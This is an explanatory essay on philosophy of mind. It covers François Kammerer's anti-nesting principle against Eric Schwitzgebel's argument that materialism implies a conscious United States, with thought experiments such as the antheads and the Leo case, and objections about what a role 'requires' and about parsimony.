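# François Kammerer's materialist case against a conscious United States

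## Why a materialist might have to accept a conscious United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that materialists, who take the mind to be physical, should probably accept that the United States has its own stream of experience. François Kammerer, then a graduate student in Paris, replied with a restricted principle that lets materialists reject this conclusion. Both start from materialism but disagree about what it implies for a physical system made up of people.

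A thing is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that thing. Schwitzgebel prefers to explain the term by example. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he listed seeing what is in front of you, feeling pain when you drop something heavy on your toe, and silently singing "Happy Birthday" to yourself. A fact you know but have not thought about for the past five minutes is also mental, but it is not part of your experience at that moment. The definition does not require a conscious creature to reflect on itself.

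Materialism is the view that consciousness depends only on how material things are organized. On this view, a person and a bowl of chicken soup contain similar chemicals, but only the person has experiences because only the person's matter is organized in the right way. Many materialists think that what matters is functional organization, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. The parts can be made of any material, so a brain and a computer could in principle have the same functional organization.

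Group consciousness is experience that belongs to a group itself, beyond the experiences of its members. A headline that America is angry usually means that many Americans are angry. Schwitzgebel's claim is about another subject of experience, the United States itself, in addition to its 300 million or so people.

### From rabbits to scattered minds

The argument begins with rabbits. Most materialists grant that a rabbit sees, feels pain and perhaps feels fear, because its biology and nervous system are so similar to a human's. They therefore accept that consciousness does not require much intelligence.

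Materialists also tend to grant consciousness to intelligent aliens, even ones with very different anatomy. An alien that traded, joked and wrote essays about its own dreams would strike most people as conscious, and Schwitzgebel regards denying this as Earthly chauvinism. In a comment under the blog post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel (2014) allowed that this step requires materialists to give functional roles and outward behavior a great deal of weight, though not to accept strict functionalism, the doctrine that mental states simply are functional states.

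The argument then uses two invented species. The Sirian supersquids live in the oceans of a planet around Sirius and are as clever and talkative as human beings. Most of a supersquid's brain lies in nodes spread through its thousand tentacles. The nodes signal to one another with light, which is faster than chemical nerve signals. The tentacles can detach, and because the light signals still cross the gap, a supersquid can send its limbs over a wide stretch of sea and go on thinking as a single animal with hardly any delay. If it is conscious with its limbs attached, it is hard to see why it would stop being conscious when they detach, so a conscious thing need not be in one piece.

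The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and behave like people, except that they think about ten times more slowly. They move to Earth, take jobs, win political office and love Shakespeare. Instead of neurons, an anthead's head and hump contain ten million ants, each a fraction of a millimeter across, with its own sense organs and nervous system. No single ant knows anything about Shakespeare. The anthead's conversation arises from interactions among the ants, as a human's arises from interactions among neurons. Schwitzgebel sees no reason in principle why the ants could not carry out any computation that a brain can.

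If rabbits and aliens both count as conscious, then so should a creature that is scattered in space and not very intelligent. Schwitzgebel imagines the squidbit, a squid-like animal about as intelligent as a rabbit, which throws off its limbs when a predator chases it. He then supposes that squidbits evolve. The central body shrinks until it does little except produce new limbs, the limbs learn to feed themselves, and a thousand of them move into a mobile hive that looks something like a woolly mammoth. The individual has become a colony, which has in turn become an individual, and a biologist could not draw a sharp line at any step. On this view, being a group does not by itself rule out being conscious.

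A materialist can reject an earlier step of the argument. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires language can deny it to rabbits, but must then deny it to dogs and human infants as well. Requiring language may not exclude the United States anyway, since the country issues statements and threats. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires neurons, or something close to them, can deny it to antheads. One of the best-known arguments for this view comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*. Block imagined giving a two-way radio to each of the billion people of China, who for an hour jointly run an artificial body with the functional organization of one human being. Block doubts that there is anything it is like to be that system. Schwitzgebel replies that people who rely on common sense to deny that the Chinese system is conscious would also call a talking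 Martian conscious, whatever it had in its head. They still have to explain which feature of neurons matters, and he finds the well-developed candidates, such as integrated information processing and self-monitoring, in the United States.

### What the United States has in common with a brain

The comparison starts with sheer quantity. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with an average of about 10³ connections each:

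10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ connections

The United States has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but they pass a lot of information to one another through their eyes. An eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and most people spend most of their time looking at surroundings that people have shaped. Schwitzgebel counts just one three-hundredth of this stimulation as communication from person to person:

(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections

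The match is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. The fraction is a guess, and a light-sensitive cell is an input channel, which is not obviously comparable to a link between two neurons. Schwitzgebel himself thinks it is probably too simple to treat links between neurons as all that matters in a brain. But his argument does not require the United States to match the human brain. A mouse has under 10⁸ neurons, so at a thousand connections each it would have at most 10¹¹ connections. The figure for the United States could be a thousand times too high and the country would still have that many.

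Moving a large quantity of information would not be enough for consciousness. An enormous file download does that, presumably without any conscious experience. It also seems to matter that the information serves coordinated, goal-directed action, and perhaps that the system keeps track of itself. Schwitzgebel finds examples of such action in the history and government of the United States. The country expanded west as its population grew. When Al Qaeda struck New York, the country responded through many branches of government and through the public at large. Its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into them. Its spies located Osama bin Laden, and it killed him. It also watches space for asteroids.

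The United States also monitors itself. The Pentagon tracks the Army's actions and its own, and the Census Bureau counts the residents. The country reports on itself too. The State Department announces its position on foreign affairs, and Congress passes resolutions about what Americans love and hate. The country can readily report who won the last presidential election and the approximate unemployment rate, but not how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA. Schwitzgebel doubts that a hamster does better than the United States on information, coordination or intelligence. One objection is that all this is only people doing things. In a later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel replies that everything a person does is likewise only cells doing things, and no materialist concludes from this that the person has no experiences.

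Schwitzgebel concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is *probably* conscious, and he calls this conclusion "conditional and gappy". He did not derive it from any one theory of consciousness, because few materialists have discussed groups and many theories cover only human beings or vertebrates. He looked closely at four ambitious theories and thought that each favored a conscious United States, but the four theorists disagreed. He doesn't claim to know what, if anything, it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo. He is also unsure whether his argument gives a reason to believe in a conscious United States, a reason to distrust theories of mind that aim to cover every possible creature, or a challenge to materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes the United States. He says he would welcome such a criterion if there were other reasons to accept it.

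### Can a conscious thing have conscious parts?

Unlike a brain, a nation has parts that are themselves conscious. An anti-nesting principle rules out conscious wholes with conscious parts, either always or under stated conditions.

In *The Nature of Mental States*, an influential early statement of functionalism, Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. On this view, anything with the right kind of functional organization can feel pain, whether it is a mammal, an octopus or something from another planet. Putnam added the condition that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have that kind of organization on their own. He said this was to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain feelers", and gave no other argument for it.

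Schwitzgebel objects that the condition has no connection with the rest of the theory. If function matters and material does not, it is odd to make a single exception for material that happens to be conscious. If the ants can feel pain, Putnam's rule also has the implausible consequence that an anthead that burns its foot feels nothing, even though it cries out, complains and describes the pain as anyone else would.

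A rule against any conscious parts would imply that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites feel no pain, so Block considered a rule against only those conscious parts that play a crucial role in giving the whole its functional organization. He then imagined a region of space where people far smaller than electrons fly tiny ships that imitate the particles of ordinary matter. A colonist who eats and breathes there for a few years comes to consist mostly of such ships. The colonist's synapses work exactly as before, and Block sees no reason to think that the colonist would feel or think any less. Schwitzgebel retells the story with tiny conscious organisms that each take over the job of one neuron. Under a simple anti-nesting rule, the person would stop having experiences but would still behave normally and talk about them. Block suggested that whether the whole is conscious depends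 on how the minds of its parts contribute to its working, not just on how much mind it contains.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi also proposes an anti-nesting rule, but on different grounds. His integrated information theory ties consciousness to integrated information, roughly the information in a system as a whole beyond what its parts hold separately. Under his "exclusion postulate", when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. Two people in conversation integrate far more information within each head than between them, so each person is conscious but the pair is not. Tononi defends the postulate by appealing to Occam's razor, the maxim against positing more things than necessary, and to the apparent absurdity of two people forming a joint mind when they talk. Schwitzgebel finds the second appeal weak because Tononi's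 theory attributes a tiny amount of experience even to a photodiode.

Schwitzgebel's counterexample to the exclusion postulate is an election. With enough voters and ballot measures, organized in the right way, the country could integrate more information than any one voter's brain. Under the postulate, the country would then be conscious and the voters would not. This change would have to happen at an exact point, since one quantity either exceeds another or does not. A single extra ballot in the mail could therefore end every voter's experience, even though their brains worked as before and they went on discussing the results. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, identified the broader materialist idea that such rules violate, which is that beings much alike in behavior, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary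 history should not differ radically in whether they are conscious.

The election example counts only against a rule that can take consciousness away from the parts. Putnam's rule can't do this, because it denies pain only to the swarm and not to the bees. The example of the tiny organisms threatens any rule that considers whether the parts are conscious but ignores whether their consciousness makes a difference to the whole.

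### Dretske's and Chalmers's objections

Two philosophers wrote to Schwitzgebel with other reasons to deny that the United States could be conscious. Fred Dretske's reason was that its representations, the states in it that stand for things in the world, depend on the conscious states of others. A column of mercury represents the temperature because people use it as a thermometer, and that use does not give the mercury experiences. Dretske called such representations conventional and thought that a conscious thing must have natural ones.

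Schwitzgebel accepts the point about thermometers, but notes that citizens are parts of the United States, unlike a thermometer's users, who are outside it. If the purposes come from inside and the parts work together properly, he sees no more reason to dismiss the official American position on Iran's nuclear program than to dismiss an anthead's opinion of Shakespeare. Ruling out every dependence on the purposes of a system's parts would also raise the problem of tiny organisms again, because a person could lose consciousness by inhaling tiny people whose actions fitted smoothly into the brain's workings.

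David Chalmers suggested a possible difficulty, without endorsing it. The United States may be able to do complex things largely because its people can, and only to a small extent because of the functional relations between them. If an anthead had just two small people in its hump, who steered it by talking to each other, it would be natural to count only two streams of experience.

Schwitzgebel answers that this excludes the United States only if two claims hold. First, the country must have no complex capacity that comes largely from the relations between people, which is risky to assume without evidence. Second, it must be impossible for a conscious being to owe the relevant capacities largely to its subsystems. Yet a rabbit may well spot a snake mainly through the work of its visual system, which then passes the result on to the rest of the animal. Some leading theories describe the human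 mind similarly, as many specialized processes competing to spread their results. Schwitzgebel sets aside the anthead with two people in its hump as too unlike a country of 300 million.

The comparison with the rabbit leaves out that American diplomats, soldiers and voters think about the United States, and that much of what the country does depends on those thoughts. Nobody supposes that a rabbit's visual system has conscious thoughts about the rabbit. Kammerer's restricted principle starts from that difference.

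## Kammerer's principle, its verdicts and the groups it leaves open

In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, Kammerer (2015) assumes that conscious states depend on functional organization, so two things with the same functional organization would have the same conscious states. He does not choose between theories of consciousness. He admits that not every materialist accepts the assumption, because some identify human consciousness with a specific biological process.

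Some opponents of materialism accept it too. David Chalmers thinks that experience is something over and above the physical world, but that laws of nature tie it to functional organization. Kammerer therefore says only that having a functional property is sufficient for having a conscious state, not that the property *is* the state, so a dualist like Chalmers can accept the claim. Chalmers thus faces the puzzle about the United States as well, and Kammerer's solution is also available to him. In 2017, Orli Dahan argued that the puzzle is not specific to materialism. Dahan traces it to the problem of other minds, the question of how anyone can know that something else has experiences, which most current theories of mind face.

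### The two conditions

A theory of the kind that Kammerer has in mind identifies which functional properties are sufficient for which conscious states. It might describe the organization that is enough for feeling pain, for example, or for seeing red. Kammerer adds an exception clause to this underlying theory. The clause concerns a whole, W, with a functional property P that is normally sufficient for a conscious state S. Even though W has P, it lacks S if at least one of its parts plays a role in its organization that meets both of these conditions:

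- Condition A: the role requires the part to have a conscious state R that represents W. More exactly, the part must have a functional property Q, which is sufficient for R.
- Condition B: if no part of W played a role of this kind, W would no longer have P, or any other property sufficient for S.

R can be any conscious state, such as a belief, an emotion or a hope, and it can be about what W is, does or should do. Under this principle, a group does not really have a conscious state if it seems to have that state only because some of its members are conscious of the group. Schwitzgebel gives a similar short version. Kammerer thought it broadly correct but suspected that it gave too little weight to condition B.

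A single part can make the exception relevant, but condition B concerns what would happen if *no* part played such a role. If one American stopped thinking about the United States, the country would carry on as before because millions of others would still do so. The country meets condition B as long as it could not carry on if all Americans stopped.

The exception rules out only the state S. A group might lack one conscious state because that state would depend on its members' thoughts about the group, but still have other conscious states that don't depend on such thoughts. Kammerer also suggests that Putnam went wrong by thinking of parts as pieces of material. Kammerer is concerned with functional parts and what their consciousness contributes to the whole.

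### The country, the antheads and the tiny organisms

Americans have conscious beliefs about what the United States is and does, and opinions about what it should do. Kammerer imagines replacing Americans with neurons or simple computers, or with people who have no idea that they form a group. He thinks such a country could not do the complex things that made the United States look conscious. He concludes that the United States meets both conditions and is therefore not conscious.

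Kammerer's argument is most convincing for activities like foreign policy. A State Department official cannot announce the country's position without thinking about the country. But Schwitzgebel also mentions the farmers, truckers, home builders and bankers who keep the country going, and notes that some of its coordination arises from the bottom up. A trucker can deliver food without thinking about the United States. Since the principle applies to one mental state at a time, Kammerer must also claim that whatever organization would remain without thoughts about the country is too simple for any conscious state. That may well be true of a country whose inhabitants had never heard of it, but he asserts it without much argument.

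The antheads, by contrast, can be conscious under Kammerer's principle. The ants have no conscious states that represent the whole animal, so condition A fails. Condition B also fails, because neurons could do the ants' job without being conscious. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, uses the antheads as a counterexample to Tononi's rule, but they are not a counterexample to Kammerer's principle, which Roelofs calls "more limited". Roelofs suspects that anti-nesting principles appeal to people because it seems strange that a mind could consist entirely of other minds. Kammerer's principle allows this if the smaller minds can do their work without thinking about the larger one.

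The neurons that Block's tiny organisms replace did their work without being conscious, so condition B fails and the person goes on having experiences. Kammerer says that this holds even if condition A is met. In his later book, Schwitzgebel objects that under Kammerer's principle you could lose consciousness by inhaling a tiny person with the right kind of knowledge or motivation. But this would happen only if the tiny person's thoughts about you made possible something that your brain could not otherwise do, and you would then lose only the conscious states that depended on it.

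Schwitzgebel sees some appeal in the idea behind the principle. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious* (2016), he gives the example of a car and its driver. Presumably the driver is conscious, but the car and driver together are not a second conscious being, because the system's behavior depends too heavily on the person directing it. The anthead with two small people in its hump seems similar. To steer it, the people have to think about where it is and where it should go, so Kammerer's principle gives the result that Chalmers's objection was meant to capture.

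The principle also allows for conscious groups of human beings. Kammerer says that people may already belong, without any of them knowing it, to some vast collective organization that has experiences. They could discover the group without ending its consciousness, as long as they kept behaving as before. If the discovery changed their behavior in ways that made the group's organization more complex, the group could keep its old conscious states but could not gain new ones from the added complexity.

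### The theorem that nobody can understand

Kammerer uses a variation on Block's story to show how the principle can rule out one conscious state and leave the rest. In his version, very clever tiny organisms have replaced some of a person's neurons. As long as they only do what the neurons did, the person remains conscious as usual. The organisms then decide to make the person talk about a mathematical theorem too complex for any normal human to understand. A listener would be tempted to think that the person understood it.

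Kammerer says that the person has no conscious thoughts about the theorem. The organisms can make the person talk about it only by thinking about the person and what the person should say, which meets condition A. Without those thoughts, the person could not talk about the theorem, which meets condition B. The person's ordinary experiences continue, probably along with the new experience of hearing their own voice discuss the theorem.

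An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested a harder case, in which the organisms directly change the person's brain to insert a conscious thought about the theorem. Here the organisms seem merely to cause the thought. It is hard to see why that should make the thought any less conscious, even if the person is not really its author.

Kammerer replies that it depends on whether the organisms have to keep intervening. He agrees that if they change the brain once, and the person can then discuss the theorem without their help, the person has conscious thoughts about the theorem. The organisms have changed the person's functional organization without becoming part of it, as a surgeon might. To be part of it, they would have to keep contributing to what the person can do.

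Now suppose that the person can go on talking about the theorem only if the organisms intervene permanently. The organisms are then part of the person's functional organization, and both conditions apply. Kammerer accepts that the person has no conscious thoughts about the theorem, although the intervention may change the person's experience in other ways. He reasons that only the organisms have the abilities needed for the thoughts to be about the theorem, and that their activity partly constitutes the person's "thoughts" as well as causing them.

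Kammerer doesn't find this verdict very counterintuitive, and it isn't when the organisms produce everything the person says on the subject. It is harder to accept in intermediate cases. Suppose that the change to the brain wears off after a day and the organisms renew it each night. During the day, the person can explain the theorem as well as someone whose brain the organisms have changed permanently. But the first person's ability depends on the organisms' continuing work, so Kammerer would apparently have to say that only the second person has conscious thoughts about the theorem.

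### Do Americans think about the right thing?

Condition A applies only if the parts represent W itself. Schwitzgebel defines the United States as a concrete, spatially spread-out thing that consists at least partly of people, and he doubts that Americans represent that thing. When people talk about the United States, they may instead mean the government, the nation, or the land and perhaps the people on it.

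His best guess at the entity that might be conscious matches none of these. It includes the citizens and residents, their computers, perhaps their household goods and roads, and maybe even the air between people, but not the terrain or unharvested crops. This boundary separates the country's internal thinking, such as messages between computers, from its use of outside resources, such as farming and mining. If nobody has this entity in mind, condition A fails, and Kammerer's principle does not rule out that it is conscious.

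When Schwitzgebel raised this point in an online exchange, Kammerer first answered that people can refer to something without describing it accurately. Sailors who believed whales were fish were still talking about whales. Some philosophers think that certain things are "reference magnets", which our words and thoughts tend to refer to because they form more natural units than their rivals. Kammerer's second answer was that if the country in Americans' minds were different from the one Schwitzgebel meant, Schwitzgebel's country would be unlikely to act so coherently. It would also be surprising that Schwitzgebel had managed to think of it when its own members had not.

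In his published reply, Schwitzgebel calls it risky to rely on reference magnets, since his version of the United States would have to be a stronger magnet than every other candidate. Kammerer's second answer seems better. The country's coherent behavior is much of the evidence that it is conscious, and that behavior would be hard to explain if officials and voters were thinking about something unrelated. But they might be thinking about the government, which is only part of Schwitzgebel's entity. Kammerer could extend condition A to thoughts about an important part of W, but he would then have to explain which parts are important enough.

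In his later book, Schwitzgebel argues that it is hard to find a sense of "representing the whole" that gives the right verdict on both the antheads and the United States. In a weak sense, an ant might represent the whole anthead just by tracking the anthead's location, as some systems in a human brain may do for the person. The principle might then exclude the antheads. In a more demanding sense, a part would have to represent the whole as a concrete entity with conscious states of its own. Americans may not think of their country that way, so the principle might fail to exclude the United States.

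The weak sense is less of a problem than it looks. The antheads would still fail condition B, because neurons could track the anthead's position just as well as conscious ants could. Kammerer also doesn't need the demanding sense, because his condition covers thoughts about what the country does or should do, and people can have such thoughts without believing that the country is conscious. Whether something unconscious could also do the citizens' work is a harder question, and the answer depends on what it means for a role to *require* a conscious state.

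### Other groups

Even if the principle excludes the United States, it may not exclude every existing group. Schwitzgebel says he mainly wants to show that, given materialism, there are probably conscious groups of people in the real world, or at least ones that would be easy to arrange. He chose the United States because it seemed the most plausible example. If Kammerer accepted that some other group was conscious, the two would disagree only about a detail. Kramer sides with Schwitzgebel in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, arguing that Kammerer can at best exclude groups organized much like the United States, which leaves other everyday groups as possible candidates.

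But many everyday groups resemble the United States in the way that matters to Kammerer. Kramer discusses corporations and boards of directors, and a director who votes on a company's future has to think about the company. An army or a university also depends on people who think about it. The best candidates for exemption are groups whose members need not know they belong, such as all the buyers and sellers in a large market. But a market has no spokespeople and adopts no policies, so it lacks some of the features that made the United States a promising example.

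Kammerer considers it an advantage that his principle permits some conscious groups. He thinks group consciousness is possible, although he doesn't think any actual group has it. He told Schwitzgebel that a counterintuitive example from the real world would be more of a problem, but that he could not think of one. He added that several anti-nesting principles, including his own, could be true together, each excluding cases that the others allow.

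Kammerer would need more than one principle to exclude everything he wants to. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that some visual pathways in the human brain do not contribute to what a person consciously sees, yet resemble the pathways that let crocodiles see. If crocodiles have visual experiences, perhaps these pathways do too. Kammerer wanted to reject this conclusion but conceded that his principle could not rule it out. His belief that no actual group is conscious must likewise rest partly on something else. Schwitzgebel granted that the principle, if accepted, would put the burden of proof back on him in the case of the United States. He thought it less clear where the burden would lie for his more general argument about groups.

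### The brain and the person

Another worry from the exchange is about people and their brains. If a brain kept alive in a vat could be conscious, then perhaps the brain inside a living person is conscious too. That brain is a part of the person and represents the person, who could not act intelligently if it didn't. Kammerer's principle then seems to imply that your brain is conscious and you are not. Someone who instead assumes that you are conscious could use a general anti-nesting rule to conclude that your brain is not.

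The same critic thought the principle gave no reason to favor the citizens over the country. If a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts, perhaps the United States is conscious and its citizens are not. Kammerer's wording excludes this, because his principle can rule out conscious states only in the whole.

The wording does not help in the same way with the brain and the person, since most people want to say that the person, the larger of the two, is conscious. Kammerer replied that his principle is not a theory of consciousness, and that one must use the underlying theory to decide whether the brain or the person is conscious before applying the principle. If only the person is conscious, the brain has no conscious states that could meet condition A. If the brain is the conscious one, the principle rules out only a second, separate stream of experience in the person, which almost nobody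 believes in.

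## Two objections: what "required" means, and whether the principle is ad hoc

Condition A applies only if a role in the group *requires* the member who fills it to be conscious of the group. In his 2016 reply, Schwitzgebel argued that Kammerer has no good way to interpret "requires". He also doubted there was any reason to accept the principle apart from a wish to avoid concluding that the United States is conscious.

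### Leo's week

Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious group that includes a man named Leo. The group sees Sector 27A of the Tonga Trench only because Leo manages the video feeds from there. On Monday, Leo does not know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but he does his work as before. He now thinks about the group, but his work does not require him to, so condition A is not met and the group continues to see the trench.

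On Wednesday, Leo is depressed and decides to stop. Then he realizes that the group would lose its view of the trench, and feels obliged to continue. Nobody else notices his hesitation, and he processes the feeds exactly as he did on Monday. But in a loose sense his work now requires him to think about the group, because otherwise he would have stopped. If that is enough for condition A, the group loses its visual experience of the trench on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday, when Leo feels better and no longer needs the thought to keep him going.

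The group says and does the same things about the trench all week. Schwitzgebel doesn't consider the case decisive, because he expects every theory in this area to have some very odd consequences. But part of the appeal of Kammerer's principle is that it fits people's intuitions, so odd results count against it.

The case resembles an argument by Chalmers. Imagine a switch that transfers the work of one region of a person's brain to a silicon copy and back again. If the copy produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experiences without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the same functional organization always produces the same experiences. Kammerer assumes this from the start, so a group with flickering experiences is especially awkward for him. He could say that Leo's moods are part of the group's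 organization when it is described in fine enough detail. But then the group's experience would depend on details that make no difference to what the group does.

### Laura and Sunyi

Kammerer had answered earlier versions of the objection in an online exchange in October 2015. Schwitzgebel had only sketched the problem by then, so Kammerer made up an example. In it, Laura does her part on Monday because of her thoughts about the group, and does exactly the same thing on Tuesday without those thoughts. Kammerer agreed that it would be a problem if the group's experience differed between the two days, but he denied that his principle has this result. Since Laura can do her part without thinking about the group, as she does on Tuesday, condition B fails on both days and the group has the experience on both.

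Schwitzgebel then posted a draft of the Leo case, in which the person watching the feeds was named Sunyi Lopes. This time Kammerer answered that the group has no visual experience of the trench on any day. He argued that Sunyi's behavior could not produce such an experience on its own, because the experience would also depend on where she is, the job she holds, her reasons for taking it and the machines people have built around her. Kammerer thought all this required at least some important members to think about the group, whether or not Sunyi did.

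Both answers keep the verdict the same from day to day, but Laura's group has the experience and Sunyi's does not. This is because Kammerer asks whether Laura's own contribution requires thoughts about the group, whereas in Sunyi's case he asks whether anyone's does, and assumes that somebody had to have the group in mind to set up her job. The answers are consistent if Laura's group came together without anyone planning it. But Schwitzgebel could then tell Leo's story about a group like Laura's, and Kammerer would have to rely on his answer about Laura.

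The answer about Sunyi also fits badly with Kammerer's example of the surgeon, who changes a brain without becoming part of its functional organization. An engineer who installed Sunyi's equipment and then left seems no different from the surgeon. Kammerer therefore needs members who must *keep* thinking about the group, such as managers who decide which parts of the sea it should watch. If the founders set everything up and left the work to people who knew only their own tasks, his principle would allow the group to see the trench.

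### Can a role require consciousness at all?

In the published version, Schwitzgebel considers a reply much like Kammerer's answer about Laura. Leo did his job on Monday without thinking about the group, so in a stricter sense of "require", the job doesn't require such thoughts on Wednesday either. But if Kammerer makes the requirement too strict, condition A becomes almost impossible to meet. Suppose each American is replaced by a duplicate that is made up of smaller people but behaves exactly like the original. If these smaller people have to think about the duplicate in order to run it, then by Kammerer's principle the duplicate has no conscious thoughts about the United States. Yet the duplicates vote, argue and announce policies just as the originals did. It seems to follow that none of these jobs strictly requires the person doing it to be conscious of the country, and so that the principle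 no longer excludes a conscious United States.

The duplicates may be less damaging than they look. To make a duplicate diplomat discuss an American treaty, the smaller people inside presumably have to think about the United States. They are parts of the United States too, so the country still depends on parts that are conscious of it. If they could do their work by following simple rules, nonconscious parts could replace them. Condition B would then fail for the diplomat, who would have conscious thoughts about the country after all. Kammerer could deal with the duplicates by extending condition A to roles that require the part, or something inside it, to be conscious of the whole.

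Kammerer doesn't say exactly how strict the requirement should be, but he does say in condition A that it must come from the nature of the role. To monitor video of the sea floor, Leo has to recognize what is on the screen. His concern for the group only gives him a motive, and a pay raise might have worked just as well. A diplomat who explains American policy has to think about the United States because the job is about the United States. Kammerer's wording therefore suggests that Leo's mood makes no difference on Wednesday, but the diplomat's thoughts still count.

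However, the diplomat's thoughts about the country might not have to be conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that Kammerer's principle gives a major role to conscious representations of complicated things like countries. Some philosophers deny that abstract thought involves any experience beyond the mental images and inner speech that come with it. Others might say that conscious representations don't affect how well people do important cognitive tasks. If unconscious representations of the country would be enough for the diplomat's work, condition A fails.

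### Inhaling a tiny person

The meaning of "required" also matters to Schwitzgebel's objection that you could lose consciousness by inhaling a tiny person with the right knowledge or motivations. If the tiny person does the work of one neuron only out of loyalty to you, that person is in Leo's position on Wednesday. A reading of "required" that allows Leo's group to be conscious would therefore allow you to remain conscious too.

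In the harder case, tiny organisms make a person discuss a theorem that no human can understand. Kammerer grants that a single change to the brain could give the person conscious thoughts about the theorem, so neurons arranged in the right way could do what the organisms do. In the case where tiny organisms replace ordinary neurons, Kammerer says condition B fails because neurons could do the same work. If he applied that test here, condition B would fail again, and the person would have conscious thoughts about the theorem even while relying on the organisms.

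To avoid this, Kammerer could ask only what would happen if the organisms stopped, and ignore what might replace them. But then flickering experiences are possible again. Suppose a switch transfers the work back and forth between the organisms and a specially altered part of the brain. The person's conscious thoughts about the theorem would come and go while the person kept explaining it in the same words. Schwitzgebel objects to principles of this kind because they make consciousness depend on small internal differences that the person could not report or notice by introspection. The objection applies here, even though the principle does not threaten the rest of the person's experience.

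### Is there an independent reason for the principle?

In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, Kammerer tries to derive his principle from Occam's razor. He says that we call things conscious partly to explain their behavior, and that, other things being equal, the simplest explanation is the one that introduces the fewest things. He concludes that we should not call something conscious if the mental states of other subjects already explain what it does, especially if those mental states are about that very behavior. Nobody thinks that a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's thoughts explain how it moves. In Kammerer's view, the thoughts of Americans similarly explain what the United States does.

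This suggests an answer to a question in Schwitzgebel's later book. He asks why the whole should lose consciousness because a part represents it, and what the mechanism could be. Kammerer can answer that there is no mechanism because no consciousness is lost. The citizens' thoughts explain the country's behavior, and so remove a reason to think that it was ever conscious. An anthead is different because no ant has thoughts about Shakespeare that could explain the anthead's opinion of him.

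But removing one reason to believe in something does not show that it isn't there. If the United States has an organization sufficient for consciousness, it is conscious whether or not anyone needs its consciousness to explain its behavior. The puppet is a poor comparison because it has no such organization, so a materialist can deny that it is conscious without mentioning the puppeteer.

Schwitzgebel also argues that Kammerer's reasoning proves too much. In principle, the activity of cells or molecules could explain everything a person does, and the movements of particles could explain why a window broke when a baseball hit it. If an explanation in terms of the parts always made the whole unnecessary, there would be no reason to believe in human consciousness or baseballs. Philosophers usually reply that larger things exist and have effects even when their parts can explain the same events,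 but someone who believes in group consciousness can make the same reply.

Kammerer's rule covers only the mental states of other subjects, so it doesn't directly count against people or baseballs. Schwitzgebel answers that this restriction makes the rule look ad hoc. He sees no reason to accept a simplicity principle for minds without a similar one for everything else. Kammerer could say that a citizen's wishes and a country's wishes are explanations of the same kind, and so compete in a way that wishes and molecules do not. Even then, he would have to show that the two compete, since a country may want something *because* its citizens want it.

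Explanations that refer to the group may even be simpler. Schwitzgebel asks why an army landed at one place and not another, and the answer may be that the landing place gave it the clearest path to the capital. An explanation based on the motives of each general, sergeant and private would be far more complicated. This is a good reason to talk about what an army wants, but a weaker reason to think that it has experiences, because the explanation works equally well if the army pursues its goal without feeling anything.

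### Tables, chairs and minds

Roelofs objects to the parsimony argument on different grounds. A table does nothing that its legs and top do not do together, but hardly anyone thinks it is extravagant to believe in tables as well as their parts. Occam's razor is a rule against assuming that unnecessary things exist, and on this view a whole is not an extra thing beyond its parts. If so, the same could be true of a conscious country and its citizens.

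This objection is especially strong against materialists. If experience is nothing more than the right organization, a country's experience adds nothing to the world once the country has that organization. For a dualist like Chalmers, every stream of experience is something beyond the physical world, so one more stream is an addition. The argument from simplicity may therefore support Kammerer's principle better for dualists than for the materialists he mainly wants to help.

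Kammerer addressed the issue during the 2015 exchange, after Schwitzgebel raised an early version of the baseball problem. He distinguished simplicity in what exists from simplicity in how we describe it. He agreed that a materialist does not regard consciousness as an extra ingredient. But he argued that "consciousness", like "chair", is a useful word for describing and explaining the world, and that we follow rules of simplicity when we use such words. Without those rules, he said, there might be many chairs in front of him: the ordinary one, another made of all its atoms except one on the left, and so on.

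The same puzzle arises about people. On many views, a human body contains more than one mind, perhaps one for the person and one for the brain. If every slightly different collection of atoms counts separately, there could be trillions. Roelofs has since argued that this is no more of a problem than many overlapping physical objects, so a theory can't be rejected just because it implies "too many minds." Kammerer's chair example also has little to do with countries. We avoid counting two things separately when they share nearly all their atoms, but we count both a wall and each of its bricks, and an American is much more like a brick in a wall than like a chair with one atom missing.

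Roelofs also distinguishes anti-nesting from "anti-combination," the idea that a subject's experiences cannot consist of, and be fully explained by, the experiences of smaller subjects within it. For example, a person with a sentient parasite has a conscious part, but the parasite's experiences are not part of the person's. Kammerer's principle is somewhat like anti-combination, because it excludes conscious states that would depend on what the parts consciously think. Anti-combination might therefore support his principle better than Occam's razor does. But he would first have to defend it against Roelofs, who thinks that it is false and that minds made of other minds may be common.

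In the 2015 exchange, the philosopher Pete Mandik proposed another general basis for anti-nesting principles. If there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, two minds with different experiences cannot depend on exactly the same physical facts. A group mind that depended only on its members' thinking might break this rule. But Mandik doubted that this threatened Schwitzgebel's argument, because the United States includes physical parts that don't belong to any individual mind. Kammerer wasn't persuaded either, since a group has to be organized in a special way to be conscious, and that organization is a physical difference.

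Kammerer admits that his principle remains somewhat arbitrary, but says that this is true of every theory of consciousness. Whatever physical or functional state we link to experience, we can still ask why that state goes with experience when others do not. This is a fair point about the underlying theory, but the exception Kammerer adds to it needs its own justification.

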